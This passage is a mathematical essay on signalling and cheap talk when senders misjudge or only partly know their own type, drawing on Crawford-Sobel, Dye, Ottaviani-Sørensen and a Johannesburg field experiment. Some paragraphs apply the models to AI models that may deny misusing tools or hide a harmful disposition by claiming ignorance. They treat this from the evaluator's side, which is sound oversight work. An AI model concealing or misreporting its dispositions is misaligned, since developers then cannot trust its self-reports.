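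He gains in the first example because other firms expect him to have worked hard and gained skills, so they offer him more. If they did not know about his overconfidence, they would not raise their offers, and his extra effort would leave him worse off, as Squintani's proof implies. His promotion is also weaker evidence of ability than his rival's would be. On a scale from 0 to 1, his expected ability after a promotion is 0.656, and hers would be 0.677, because she has to be more able to beat someone who works harder. Once promoted, he is still more productive than she would be, because of the skills he has gained.

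### Choosing a test without knowing whether one will pass

A degree in Santos-Pinto's model shows only what the worker believes about her ability. If the sender instead takes a test, the receiver sees which test she chose and whether she passed. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) gives a general model of this, in which a sender with noisy evidence about the truth publicly chooses a costly experiment to investigate it. The receiver updates once on seeing the choice, which depends on the sender's belief, and again on seeing the result, which depends on the truth.

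In Squintani's model, the tests are free and perfectly accurate, and a worker who passes one can get a wage elsewhere equal to the test's level. Workers who know their ability take the hardest test they can pass, so the firm learns exactly how able they are. A worker who thinks her ability is equally likely to be anywhere between $m-s$ and $m+s$ does best to take a test close to $m$. The firm infers her confidence from that choice, then offers about $m+s/2$ if she passes and $m-s/2$ if she fails.

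The difficulty is that less confident workers may copy her. Squintani shows that all levels of confidence separate only if, for any less confident worker $L$ and more confident worker $H$,

$$s_L \le \frac{s_H}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_L \ge m_H - \frac{s_H}{2}$$

The confident worker in the earlier example, whose range is 6 to 14, takes the test at 10 and earns 12 if she passes or 8 if she fails. The second condition requires that a less confident worker expect to be worth at least 8, since otherwise she would take the same test just for the failing wage.

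The first condition limits her chance of passing by luck. If she expects to be worth 9 and her range is 7 to 11, she passes the test at 10 one time in four, so copying pays 9 on average and she gains nothing. If her range is 6 to 12, she passes one time in three, and copying pays 9.33. This calculation assumes that she accepts the firm's first offer. If the worker with the range 7 to 11 turned down the offer of 8 and kept testing, she could expect about 8.5, so full separation may be harder than the conditions suggest.

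More confident workers must therefore be much less certain of their ability, with a range of possible abilities at least twice as wide at each higher level of confidence. This limits how many levels there can be. People also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa report that ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the true value only half the time. Such narrow ranges make the second condition harder to meet, because a confident worker who fails then earns almost as much as one who passes.

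### What happens after an overconfident worker fails

In the earlier example, an overconfident worker who fails her test becomes underconfident and accepts too low a wage. To earn more, she would have to pass a test set above that wage. She now thinks such a test is too hard for her, even though she would probably pass. The firm knows this and has no reason to encourage her.

If a worker passes the first test, the firm won't pay her what she now thinks she is worth, because it suspects that she is overconfident. She takes harder tests until she fails one, then settles for a fair wage. Suppose that workers who believe their range is 6 to 14 really fall between 7 and 11. Three in four fail the test at 10 and accept a wage of 8, and the rest settle for about 10.5. On average, they are paid about 8.6 but are worth 9. Because the firm cannot tell them apart from workers who hold the same belief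 accurately, those workers also have to keep taking tests after passing the first, until they fail one.

The underpayment depends on the firm's power to set wages. Squintani expects that if several firms competed for the worker and knew how common overconfidence is, they would correct for it and bid her wage up. If they did not know, she would be underpaid even with competition. The harm is greater when the tests are training courses that make workers more productive, because overconfident workers attempt courses they cannot complete, and those who have failed once skip courses they could have completed.

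The story also assumes that workers treat failure as evidence of their ability, which people often don't. Truck drivers in a study that Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa describe kept overestimating their weekly mileage, even though they learned the actual figure every week. A worker who discounts her failures would not accept the low offer, but she would keep choosing tests that are too hard.

### When the receiver can watch the sender afterwards

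If all workers know their ability and their education reveals it, an employer learns nothing more about their ability by watching them work. Santos-Pinto points out that this conflicts with studies in which employers rely less on education as they see more of a worker's performance. Workers' mistaken beliefs about their own ability could explain those findings, because an educated worker may then turn out to be less able than their education suggested, and an uneducated one more able.

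In *Job Market Signaling and Employer Learning*, Alós-Ferrer and Prat (2008) study how employers' learning about workers affects the signal itself. In their model, employers observe each worker's output over time and adjust her wage as they update their beliefs about her productivity. Output varies randomly around her true productivity, and the more it varies, the more slowly employers learn.

When workers know their productivity, the education needed for separation doesn't depend on this noise at all. It is the level $e$ at which the cost to a less productive worker equals what she could gain by passing for a productive one:

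$$c(e,\mu_l) - c(0,\mu_l) = \frac{\mu_h-\mu_l}{r+\delta}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of education, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_l$ are the two productivities, $r$ is the rate at which workers discount future income, and $\delta$ is the rate at which they leave the market. The right-hand side is the difference in lifetime income. It contains no term for the noise because employers are certain that anyone with the degree is productive, so they attribute an impostor's poor performance to bad luck and never revise their opinion.

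The result changes if workers are unsure of their productivity. In the second version of the model, workers know how easily they learn at school, but quick learners are only more likely to have high productivity. Suppose that 80% of quick learners and 20% of slow learners have productivity 2, the rest have productivity 1, and a unit of education costs a slow learner 1. Everyone works for two periods, and employers see some evidence of performance after the first. Employers initially pay 1.8 to workers with the degree and 1.2 to those without.

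A slow learner who buys the degree gains 0.6 in the first period. If her performance then reveals her productivity perfectly, she gains nothing in the second, so 0.6 units of education are enough to deter her. If performance reveals nothing, she gains 0.6 again, and deterring her takes 1.2 units. If the evidence from performance is right 80% of the time, deterring her takes about 1.04 units. Alós-Ferrer and Prat prove more generally that the separating level of education rises with the noise in output whenever even the better type of worker is unsure of her productivity. But if each worker in the two-period example knew her own productivity, separation would take 2 units however informative the evidence was, as long as it was inconclusive.

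A receiver who can soon check how a sender performs can therefore accept a less costly signal, if senders are unsure of their own ability. Economists have used a similar idea to test whether education works as a signal. They reasoned that if it does, workers should get less schooling in occupations where employers can easily see how good a worker is. They did not find this pattern and took its absence as evidence against signalling. Alós-Ferrer and Prat object that the prediction holds only if workers are unsure of their ability. Even then, employers may learn quickly in an occupation because ability makes a bigger difference to output there. That bigger difference also raises the reward for a degree, so schooling there could be higher or lower.

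They also find that learning can make a signal unnecessary. If performance is informative enough, able workers who know their ability may prefer to skip education and wait for employers to notice them, so the absence of a signal is not evidence of low ability.

### Evidence from people who misjudge themselves

Few studies directly test signalling with people who have inaccurate beliefs about themselves. Silva's (2019) master's thesis, *The effects of overconfidence in job market signaling*, used two online surveys, one for participants acting as employers and one for those acting as workers. Employers chose wages for workers with and without the signal, and workers decided at various wages whether to send it. Silva found that more low-productivity workers and fewer high-productivity workers sent the signal than theory predicts. Employers overcorrected for overconfidence, expecting more low-productivity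 workers among the senders than there were.

These choices match the four groups in Santos-Pinto's model, but false beliefs about ability are only one possible cause. Workers expected the signal to earn them a wage 53% higher than employers actually offered. A worker who knows her productivity is low might well buy the signal if she expects that wage. High wage expectations would not explain why some high-productivity workers didn't buy it, but those workers may have misunderstood the task, and two student surveys can't rule that out.

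A much larger field experiment separates the effect of better self-knowledge from that of a more credible signal. Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2022), in *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills*, tested 6,891 young jobseekers in Johannesburg on six skills, such as numeracy and communication. Before getting any results, the jobseekers guessed for three of the tests whether they had scored in the top, middle or bottom third. Only 8% guessed all three correctly, 22% overestimated themselves on all three, and 1% underestimated themselves on all three.

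The researchers then randomly assigned the jobseekers to groups according to the day they took the tests. One group received a public certificate with their results, their name and the logos of the testing agency and the World Bank. Another received a private certificate with the same kind of results but no name or logo, so employers had little reason to trust it. A control group did not receive their results. The table shows the groups' outcomes three to four months later.

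| Outcome | Control group | Private certificate | Public certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills on which belief matched the result | 39% | 51% | 55% |
| Looking mainly for jobs that suit their best skill | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| In work | 30.9% | 32.0% | 36.1% |
| Weekly earnings, compared with control group | – | +16% | +34% |

Both certificates improved self-knowledge and job choice by similar amounts, but only the public one clearly raised employment. The increase with the private certificate was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain in employment therefore seems to come from what employers learned. The higher earnings in the private group suggest that self-knowledge has some value of its own, although Carranza and colleagues cannot rule out that the private certificates also swayed a few employers.

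The experiment shows how slowly beliefs can change, since even people who had a certificate with their test results were wrong about nearly half of their skills. This counts against Squintani's assumption that one failed test is enough to turn an overconfident worker into an underconfident one. The experiment doesn't test whether costs sort people by their beliefs, because the tests were free and everyone took them.

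Overconfident and underconfident people may also respond differently to the same feedback. In *Perceived Ability and School Choices*, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana gave randomly chosen school applicants in Mexico City feedback on their academic performance, and found that the feedback improved the match between students' skills and the type of school they went to. According to an early account from the World Economic Forum (2014), underconfident students raised the share of academic programmes among their choices by 18%, while overconfident students hardly changed theirs.

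If the same happened in the example market, feedback would remove the underconfident 10% and leave the overconfident 10% in place. The average payoff would then fall from 1.32 to 1.21, below the 1.25 that workers would get if they all knew their own ability. Real schools also teach, so a student who moves to a more suitable programme may gain more than the market loses. But employers would have to interpret degrees differently. There would still be a one-in-six chance that a worker with a degree is less able, but every worker without one would now be less able.

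## Reading free statements from senders with partial knowledge

Unlike a degree, a free statement is informative only if different types want different things from the receiver, as they often do. For example, a worker may want a slightly harder project than her manager would give her, but not one far beyond her ability. In such cases, a sender who knows less about her own type can sometimes tell the receiver more than a better-informed sender could.

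### Why precise claims are not credible

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. In the worker's case, her ability $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. She makes a statement, and the manager then chooses how hard a project to give her, $a$. The manager loses $(a-t)^2$ and the worker loses $(a-t-b)^2$, so she always wants a project that is harder by $b$ than the manager wants. This gap comes from their different preferences and does not depend on how well she knows her own ability.

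Let $b$ be 0.1. If the manager believed exact figures, a worker with ability 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the manager subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the worker would claim 0.7, and each further correction would lead her to add another 0.1. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval her type lies in.

With two possible statements, "low" and "high", there is a cut-off $c$ between them. The manager responds with the average ability in each interval, $c/2$ or $(1+c)/2$. A worker exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, so the project she wants has to lie halfway between the two:

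$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

For $b = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.3, and the manager assigns projects of difficulty 0.15 and 0.65. A cut-off at 0.5 would be fairer, but workers would not keep to it. The projects would then have difficulties 0.25 and 0.75, and a worker with ability 0.45, who wants 0.55, would do better to say "high".

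A third statement is impossible here. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each interval must be $4b$ longer than the one below it, which is 0.4 in this case. Three intervals would total at least 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

The manager's average squared error, which equals the variance of ability that remains after the statement, is

$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.031$$

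compared with 0.083 if the worker said nothing. "Low" is the more precise of the two statements because it covers a range of 0.3, while "high" covers 0.7. As with admissions of harm, the statement that goes against the sender's interest tells the receiver more.

### How a worker who knows less can say more

Now suppose the worker knows only which quarter of the scale her ability lies in. A worker in the second quarter expects her ability to be 0.375, so she would like a project of 0.475. Telling the truth gets her 0.375, which is 0.1 too low, while claiming to be in the third quarter gets her 0.625, which is 0.15 too high. She therefore tells the truth, and so do workers in the other quarters. The remaining error is $0.25^2/12$, or about 0.005, a sixth of what it was when she knew her ability exactly.

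She wants a harder project as much as before, but even the smallest lie available to her would now get her a project harder than she wants. She tells the truth as long as $b$ is at most half the width of an interval, which is 1/8 when the intervals are quarters.

The worker gains too. Her expected loss is the manager's plus $b^2$, whatever the statements are, so it falls from 0.041 to 0.015.

The table extends the calculation to workers who can distinguish other numbers of equal intervals. It shows the best stable outcome for the manager when workers with the same evidence always make the same statement and tell the truth if they are indifferent.

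| Intervals the worker can tell apart | Error if she told all she knew | Statements she can credibly make | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (she knows nothing) | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 2 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 5 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.026 |
| Exact ability | 0 | 2 | 0.031 |

Communication improves as the number of intervals rises to five, then gets abruptly worse at six. With six, half an interval is less than 0.1, so a worker would claim the next interval up if the manager believed her. The best remaining option is to use one statement for the lowest interval, one for the next two and one for the top three. Unequal intervals would not help. Workers report truthfully only if every two neighbouring intervals have a combined length of at least 0.4, which is impossible with six. Among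 divisions into five, the equal one leaves the least error.

Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, found a similar pattern for stock analysts who advise investors. In their model, the investor learns most when the analyst's own information is imperfect.

A receiver who can control what the sender learns may be able to use this. In *Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010), an organisation limits how precise an expert's information is, without seeing that information. Earlier work by Dessein had suggested that when an expert's wishes are close to the organisation's, it should let the expert decide instead of asking for advice. Ivanov shows that controlling the expert's information reverses this ranking. In the example, if the worker knows her ability, the manager's loss is $b^2$, or 0.01, when she picks her own project and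 0.031 when he asks her. Asking a worker who knows only her quarter reduces the loss to 0.005.

### Only some kinds of ignorance help

Coarse evidence works because it leaves gaps between the things a worker can believe about herself, but noisy evidence may leave no gaps. Suppose a worker's self-assessment is exactly right 80% of the time and a random number otherwise, and she cannot tell which. Her expected ability can now be any number from 0.1 to 0.9. She is as tempted as before to exaggerate slightly, and the narrower range leaves less room for separate statements. The cut-off is again at an expected ability of 0.3, and the manager's error rises to 0.053. If her self-assessment were right 40% of the time or less, nothing she said would be credible.

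Senders can also be either fully informed or completely uninformed. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) add senders who know nothing about the truth and simply want the receiver's action to be as high or as low as possible. The receiver doesn't know whether a given sender is one of them. Those who want a high action always say "high", which makes the receiver worse off. With $b = 0.1$ and one sender in ten uninformed, the error rises from 0.031 to 0.040. An uninformed worker with ordinary preferences would have the same effect if she had to choose between the two statements, because she expects her ability to be 0.5 and wants a project of 0.6.

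Uninformed workers who want an easy project always say "low". This makes the statement weaker evidence of a low type, so the manager responds to it with a harder project, and informed workers become more willing to say it. Whether the manager gains depends on how reluctant informed workers were to say "low" in the first place. With one worker in ten uninformed, the error rises to 0.038 if $b$ is 0.1, but falls from 0.061 to 0.054 if $b$ is 0.2.

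Mistaken beliefs can help or hurt, depending on their direction. If a worker always underestimates her ability by 0.1 and the manager knows this, her mistake cancels her wish for a harder project. She believes her ability is $t - 0.1$, so she wants a project of difficulty $t$, which is what the manager wants to give her. Apart from complications at the ends of the scale, she can then report a precise figure and has no reason to distort it. If she overestimates her ability by 0.1, the gap between the project she wants and the one the manager wants to give her doubles to 0.2, and the error rises to 0.061. This result is of little use for senders whose overconfidence nobody has measured, because a manager who does not know about the mistake cannot correct for it.

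It also matters which distinctions the sender can't make. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of an art seller whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or an obvious fake. The buyer can't tell which. If there is no sale, both get 0, and otherwise they get the following.

| Piece | Seller | Buyer |
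|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | 1 | −5 |
| Obvious fake | −5 | −5 |

The seller loses by selling an obvious fake because it will eventually ruin her reputation. If she is an expert, she wants to sell originals and good fakes, so she would call both originals. A buyer who believed her would lose 2 on average, so there is no sale. If she knows only whether the piece is an original, she would lose 2 on average by selling a fake of unknown quality, so she tells the truth. The buyer then buys originals, and the buyer and seller each get 1/3 on average.

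The result disappears if the seller recognises obvious fakes but can't tell originals from good fakes. She still wants to sell both, and the buyer still refuses. The result also disappears if her interests overlap less with the buyer's. If she lost only 0.5 by selling an obvious fake, she would gain 0.25 on average from selling a fake of unknown quality, and would call every piece an original.

Arieli and colleagues prove that when the receiver has only two actions, as here, restricting what the sender knows never makes the receiver worse off if it makes the sender better off. They also give an efficient method for choosing which distinctions to hide from the sender. A receiver would need to know the sender's preferences in each case to use it.

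### When the sender can choose what to learn

So far the worker could not learn more than her quarter. If she could secretly learn her exact ability, she would do so and exaggerate. The manager would still respond to "second quarter" with 0.375, so anyone with an ability between 0.15 and 0.25 would now claim to be in the second quarter instead of the first. The same would happen at the next two boundaries, and in total 30% of workers would overstate their quarter. Once the manager allowed for this, the statements would lose their meaning.

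*Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2020) establishes a general limit on informative talk. If the receiver cannot see how much the sender has chosen to learn, such talk is possible only if there is also an equilibrium in which she chooses to become fully informed. The receiver therefore has to know that the sender is ignorant, and what she is ignorant of, to benefit from her ignorance.

In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015), a sender starts with no special knowledge and pays to find out which of several sets her type lies in. The receiver cannot see what she paid for. Pei proves that she tells the receiver everything she has learned, however far apart their interests are. If two findings would lead her to make the same statement, she could skip the investigation that distinguishes them, save its cost, and get the same response from the receiver.

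The proof works only if the sender can choose to learn less, learning less costs her less, and the receiver cannot see her choice. If he could see that she had skipped part of the investigation, he might respond differently to what she said, and she might prefer to pay for findings and then withhold them. Full disclosure can also fail if she chooses at random how much to investigate.

If Pei's conditions hold, a vague statement from such a sender reflects what she doesn't know, and a false one is an honest error. Her interests affect what she says only through what she decides to find out. But Frug (2013), in *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission*, notes that the receiver always learns less in Pei's equilibria than in the best one with a sender who is fully informed from the start. In Pei's version of the worker's problem, for example, dividing the scale into intervals of lengths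 $L_i$ costs her $k(1 - \sum L_i^3)$. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.02$, she finds out only whether her ability is above 0.24, and the manager's error is 0.038, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium with a fully informed worker.

If $k$ is between 0.05 and about 0.117, she can't tell the manager anything. If $k$ is between about 0.117 and 0.167, she can communicate again, but with a cut-off of 0.7 or higher, so "high" becomes more precise than "low". A receiver who assumes that statements against interest are more precise would get this case backwards. She would like to say "high" more often, but the high cost prevents it, because moving the cut-off towards the middle would require a more expensive investigation.

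Frug studies senders who learn gradually and for free. In his example, a patient has one of nine disorders, ranked by severity, or none. The doctor prefers a treatment one step stronger than the patient does. She can test for one disorder at a time and make a single report whenever she likes. In the equilibrium Frug constructs, she tests for the most severe disorder first, works downwards and reports as soon as she finds one. The patient infers the disorder from the time of the report, since he knows which test is due at that time. If the doctor finds disorder 5, she can't exaggerate by claiming disorder 6, because the time for reporting disorder 6 has already passed.

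She could change the order of the tests, since nobody sees which ones she does. If she tested for disorder 5 before disorder 6, she could pass off disorder 5 as disorder 6 and reduce her loss from 1 to 0. But if the patient had disorder 6, she would find out one step late and could get only the treatment for disorder 5, which raises her loss from 1 to 4. Both disorders are equally likely, so the swap would raise her expected loss. She does not guess early either, because treating a healthy patient would cause a large loss for both of them. Even when every patient has some disorder, the patient learns which one it is unless it is the second or third mildest.

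As Frug describes it, Ivanov later designed a two-stage procedure for receivers who fully control what the sender learns. The first stage groups types that are far apart, so the sender doesn't know which of them she is. She gets finer evidence only if her first report is truthful. This lets the receiver learn everything. In both schemes, the receiver questions the sender before she knows enough about her type to tell which lie would benefit her.

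### When every type wants approval

All of these results require the sender's preferences to depend on her type. The worker wants a harder project if she is more able, and the art seller does not want to sell an obvious fake. Applicants who all want the job, or AI models that all want to be trusted, do not meet this condition, because they want the same thing whatever their type.

If the receiver can only approve or reject, free statements from such senders are useless to it. Every sender wants approval, however much she knows about her own type, so she picks the statement most likely to get it. All the statements that senders actually make must therefore lead to approval equally often, so the decision does not depend on which one a sender makes. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

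In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) let the sender choose publicly how much to learn before she speaks. They find that if her preferences don't depend on her type, a fully informed sender could already reach every outcome this choice makes possible. In that case, hiding information from her cannot help in the way it did with the art seller.

They also cover senders whose type affects how strongly they prefer an action, but not which action they prefer. An applicant might want the job whatever her ability, but want it more if she is able. If there are two possible types and the sender ranks the actions in the same order for both, talk can be informative only if her ranking differs from the receiver's for each type. This cannot happen with two actions. The employer wants to hire the able type and reject the other, so an applicant who always wants to be hired agrees with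 the employer about the able type.

A receiver in this position has to rely on something other than the sender's interest in the outcome. The earlier calculation of a denial's evidential value relied on some senders reporting their evidence honestly. If none did, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of 1 at every hit rate. Models such as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* instead include a penalty for lying itself, so talk is no longer entirely free.

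### Offering more than two actions

When the receiver has more actions to choose from, a sender who wants approval whatever her type can still say something useful. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The buyer's value for each good, and for keeping the money, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good she sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. If she says nothing, the buyer buys half the time. If she names the better good, its expected value is 2/3, and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time.

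Better knowledge helps both the seller and the buyer here. If the seller's opinion about which good is better were right only 80% of the time, the good she recommended would be worth 0.6 on average, and the buyer would buy 60% of the time. If her opinion were right only 50% of the time, her recommendation would have no effect.

Chung and Harbaugh ran an experiment on a game of this kind, in which an expert benefits from either of two actions but not from an outside option. When the two actions were similar enough, recommendations made people less likely to choose the outside option. When people knew that the expert gained more from one of the actions, for example through a higher commission, they partly discounted recommendations for it and chose the outside option more often. These results mostly match the theory's predictions.

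The earlier question to an AI model, about which of eleven situations would lead it to misuse a tool most often, has the same form. A model that wants to be trusted has a motive to deny misusing tools, but it may have none to name one situation over another. It would have one if the developer would restrict it only in the situation it names and it cared more about some situations than others. The answer also shows only where misuse is most frequent, not how often it occurs.

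Wolitzky's second example, from Lipnowski and Ravid, shows that talk can be informative even when the sender prefers one of the actions. In a hiring version of the example, a worker is equally likely to suit job 1 or job 2. She gets 1 from job 1 and 2 from job 2, regardless of which suits her. The employer gains 1/3 from a good match and loses 1 from a bad one, so hiring is worthwhile only if the employer is at least 75% sure of the match. Workers who suit job 2 say so. Workers who suit job 1 admit it two times out of three and otherwise claim to suit job 2. A claim to suit job 2 is then true exactly 75% of the time, and the employer hires half of the workers who make it. The claim is therefore worth 1 to the worker on average, the same as admitting that she suits job 1 and getting that job for certain.

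Workers can tell such lies less often when they only partly know which job suits them. If their evidence is right 80% of the time, those whose evidence points to job 1 can claim to suit job 2 only about 9% of the time before the employer stops hiring on that claim. If the evidence is right less than 75% of the time, no statement gets anyone hired.

Wolitzky doubts that equilibria like these are robust. The sender is indifferent between her statements, yet she has to choose between them in proportions that depend on a type she doesn't care about. Even a slight preference for one of the outcomes, for reasons unrelated to her type, would decide what she says. The experiment suggests that people manage the simpler, symmetrical case reasonably well, but it only weakly supports the hiring example, which requires precise rates of lying.

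### Asking several people about the same type

A manager might instead ask two of the worker's former supervisors, who both want her to get a slightly harder project than she should. If both know her ability exactly, the manager can threaten to respond to conflicting reports by choosing a project that both would hate, so neither gains by lying alone. But if the supervisors sometimes make mistakes, even honest reports can disagree, so the manager has to respond to disagreement with whatever project best fits the evidence.

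*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) offers a solution to this problem. The receiver divides the scale into many small steps and asks each sender for a different part of the step's label. Neither part is much use alone. The labels must be arranged so that changing one part always leads to a step far from the true one.

One arrangement that works numbers the steps from 00 to 99. The first supervisor reports the last digit, and the second reports the last digit of the sum of both digits. For a worker at step 37, they report 7 and 0, and the manager works out that the first digit must be 3. If the first supervisor lies and says 6, the manager concludes that the worker is at step 46, and if only the second lies and says 1, the manager concludes 47. Neither supervisor can move her up by less than nine steps, so a supervisor who wants her only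 one or two steps higher does better to tell the truth. As with the worker who knew only her quarter, small lies are unavailable, but here the form of the question rules them out, so the senders can be well informed.

Occasional mistakes don't destroy this incentive, because it holds by some margin, but they do make the answer worse. If each supervisor is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 90% of the time. Otherwise the manager usually ends up far from the truth and can't tell. Ambrus and Lu prove that as such mistakes become rarer, the receiver can come arbitrarily close to learning the exact type, provided the scale is long compared with the senders' conflict of interest. With $b$ equal to a tenth of the scale, as in the worker's case, there is little room for such labels.

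The method is harder to use when supervisors are always slightly off than when they are usually exact and occasionally wrong. A supervisor whose impression falls near the edge of a step can't be sure which step the other supervisor's impression falls in, and so may prefer to misreport. For this kind of error, Ambrus and Lu rely on either an impartial mediator who collects the reports or a second round of talk.

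Arieli and colleagues point out that when three or more senders all know the truth, the receiver can follow the majority. No sender can change the outcome alone, so none gains by lying, even if all of them want approval. This no longer holds when the senders have imperfect knowledge. If three senders are each right 90% of the time, independently, and two of them report honestly, those two disagree 18% of the time. The third sender's report then decides the outcome, so if she wants approval, she will recommend it whatever her evidence suggests.

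## Getting a sender to admit that it does not know

A sender with no useful evidence about itself could say so. This would warn the receiver to look for evidence elsewhere, whereas a guess that sounds like knowledge might stop him from looking. But "I don't know" is hard to believe, because senders with bad news about themselves may say it to hide what they know. Senders who want to look competent may also avoid saying it even when it is true.

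### Hiding behind ignorance

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered senders who may have no information. Davies (2022) explains in *Why do experts give simple advice?* that the receiver then can't tell whether a silent sender is withholding information or has none. A sender can prove that it has information, but not that it has none.

Suppose a share $p$ of job applicants have taken an aptitude test and have a certificate with their score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The others have not taken it and don't know what they would score. The employer pays each applicant her expected score. An applicant with a certificate can show it or claim that she never took the test.

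She shows it if her score is higher than the wage for people who show nothing. The threshold $t$ is therefore equal to the average score of everyone who shows nothing, a condition that *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives for managers who report to investors. This group contains the untested applicants, a share $1-p$ with an average of $1/2$, and the applicants who are hiding a low score, a share $pt$ with an average of $t/2$. Hence

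$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + pt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad pt^2 + 2(1-p)t - (1-p) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}-(1-p)}{p}$$

If everyone had taken the test, the threshold would be zero. The best-scoring applicant among those hiding their scores would gain by showing her certificate, then the next best, and so on until nobody hid. Applicants who don't know their score prevent this because they raise the wage for everyone who shows no certificate.

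| Share of applicants who took the test | Threshold, and share of tested applicants who hide their score | Share of "I don't know" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When fewer applicants have taken the test, those who have can more easily pass as untested, so they hide their results more often. Jung and Kwon (1988) found the same pattern in an extension of Dye's model, where managers disclose more as investors become surer that the managers have information. But any given "I don't know" is more likely to be true when ignorance is common. The receiver therefore needs to know how many senders have evidence about themselves, just as he needed the hit rate to interpret a denial.

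Honest senders, too, make it easier for others to hide. *The Kind of Silence* considers managers who follow the threshold rule only some of the time. If 90% of applicants had taken the test and half of those always showed their certificates, the threshold for the other half would rise from 0.24 to 0.30. Fewer applicants would hide their results overall, but the dishonest ones would do so more often.

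Making hiders pay compensation can have the same effect. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by Dye in which higher damages for withholding information lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation pay more when a seller says nothing. A seller just below the threshold who says nothing overcharges only slightly, so she owes almost nothing and still gets the higher price. If the employer in the example recovered half of what he overpaid each hider, the threshold would again rise from 0.24 to 0.30. In a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, hiding also damages the sender's reputation, so senders disclose their worst news as well as their best.

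A receiver can work out what silence means only if he knows which threshold senders use. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that several thresholds may be possible when disclosure is costly, but in its numerical calculations only one remains once more than about 0.4% of senders really have nothing to disclose.

The same reasoning covers a yes-or-no disposition. Suppose that one AI model in ten is harmful, that half of all models know whether they are, and that those that know they are safe can prove it. If the harmful models that know it say "I don't know", a model that gives that answer has an 18% chance of being harmful. If 90% of models know, the chance rises to 53%. But AI models can rarely prove that they are safe. Without proof, a harmful model has no need to say it does not know, because it can deny being harmful as easily as a safe one can.

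### When a sender wants to look well informed

A sender may care more about whether the receiver thinks she knows her type than about what he thinks of it. She is then like an expert whose subject is herself and whose competence is how well she knows her own type.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who wants to seem well informed but doesn't know her own ability. She makes a report, and the receiver later learns the truth and judges her ability by comparing it with her report. In the simplest version there are two possible truths, and she reports her evidence honestly only if neither is much more likely than the other beforehand. If her evidence is right 80% of the time, the more likely truth must have a probability of at most 80% beforehand.

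Suppose that 10% of senders have a certain disposition, and that one sender's evidence, which is right 80% of the time, suggests that she has it. The chance that she does is still only 31%, so if she denies it, she will probably be right and look well informed. The receiver would want to know that the chance had risen from 10% to 31%, but he hears the same denial from her as from everyone else. Almost all senders might therefore deny a rare fault even if they have no wish to conceal it and only want to be right.

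Giving experts a finer scale of answers does not solve this. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence can take many values, experts can report it fully only in exceptional cases. In their main examples, experts move their reports towards what the receiver already expects, because the receiver is likely to attribute an extreme report to poor evidence.

*Professional advice*, a companion paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), shows that for one kind of evidence, experts can make at most two distinct statements. They can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. An example shows why a third statement, "I can't tell", does not work.

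Forecasters predict whether a price will rise or fall, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Half of the forecasters are competent and are right 75% of the time, and the other half are right 50% of the time. No forecaster knows which kind she is, but each knows how strong her evidence is. Her evidence gives her a chance of being right that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 75%. If everyone has to choose between "rise" and "fall", a correct forecast raises the probability that the forecaster is competent from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%.

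In this model, weak evidence is equally common among competent and incompetent forecasters, so saying "I can't tell" would leave a forecaster's reputation at 50%. A forecaster with a 57.5% chance of being right expects a reputation of 48.7% if she makes a forecast, so she would prefer not to, as would everyone else whose chance is below the average of 62.5%. The remaining forecasters then have stronger evidence on average, so a wrong forecast damages their reputation more, lowering it to 20%. The half with weaker evidence now prefer "I can't tell" as well. This continues until nobody makes a forecast, so the three statements cannot all remain in use.

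Ottaviani and Sørensen find that able experts slant their reports less when they know they are able. In their examples, experts who know their ability can always convey some information, whereas those who don't may be unable to convey any.

### Questions that nobody could answer

The forecasters say "I can't tell" too readily because they lose nothing by saying it. They would lose something if competent people usually had an answer. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, model this case with a regulator who asks an expert whether a chemical is harmful. Only good experts can interpret the scientific literature, which settles some questions but not others. A good expert learns either the answer or that there is none, while a bad expert learns nothing. Each expert knows which kind he is and cares mainly about looking competent.

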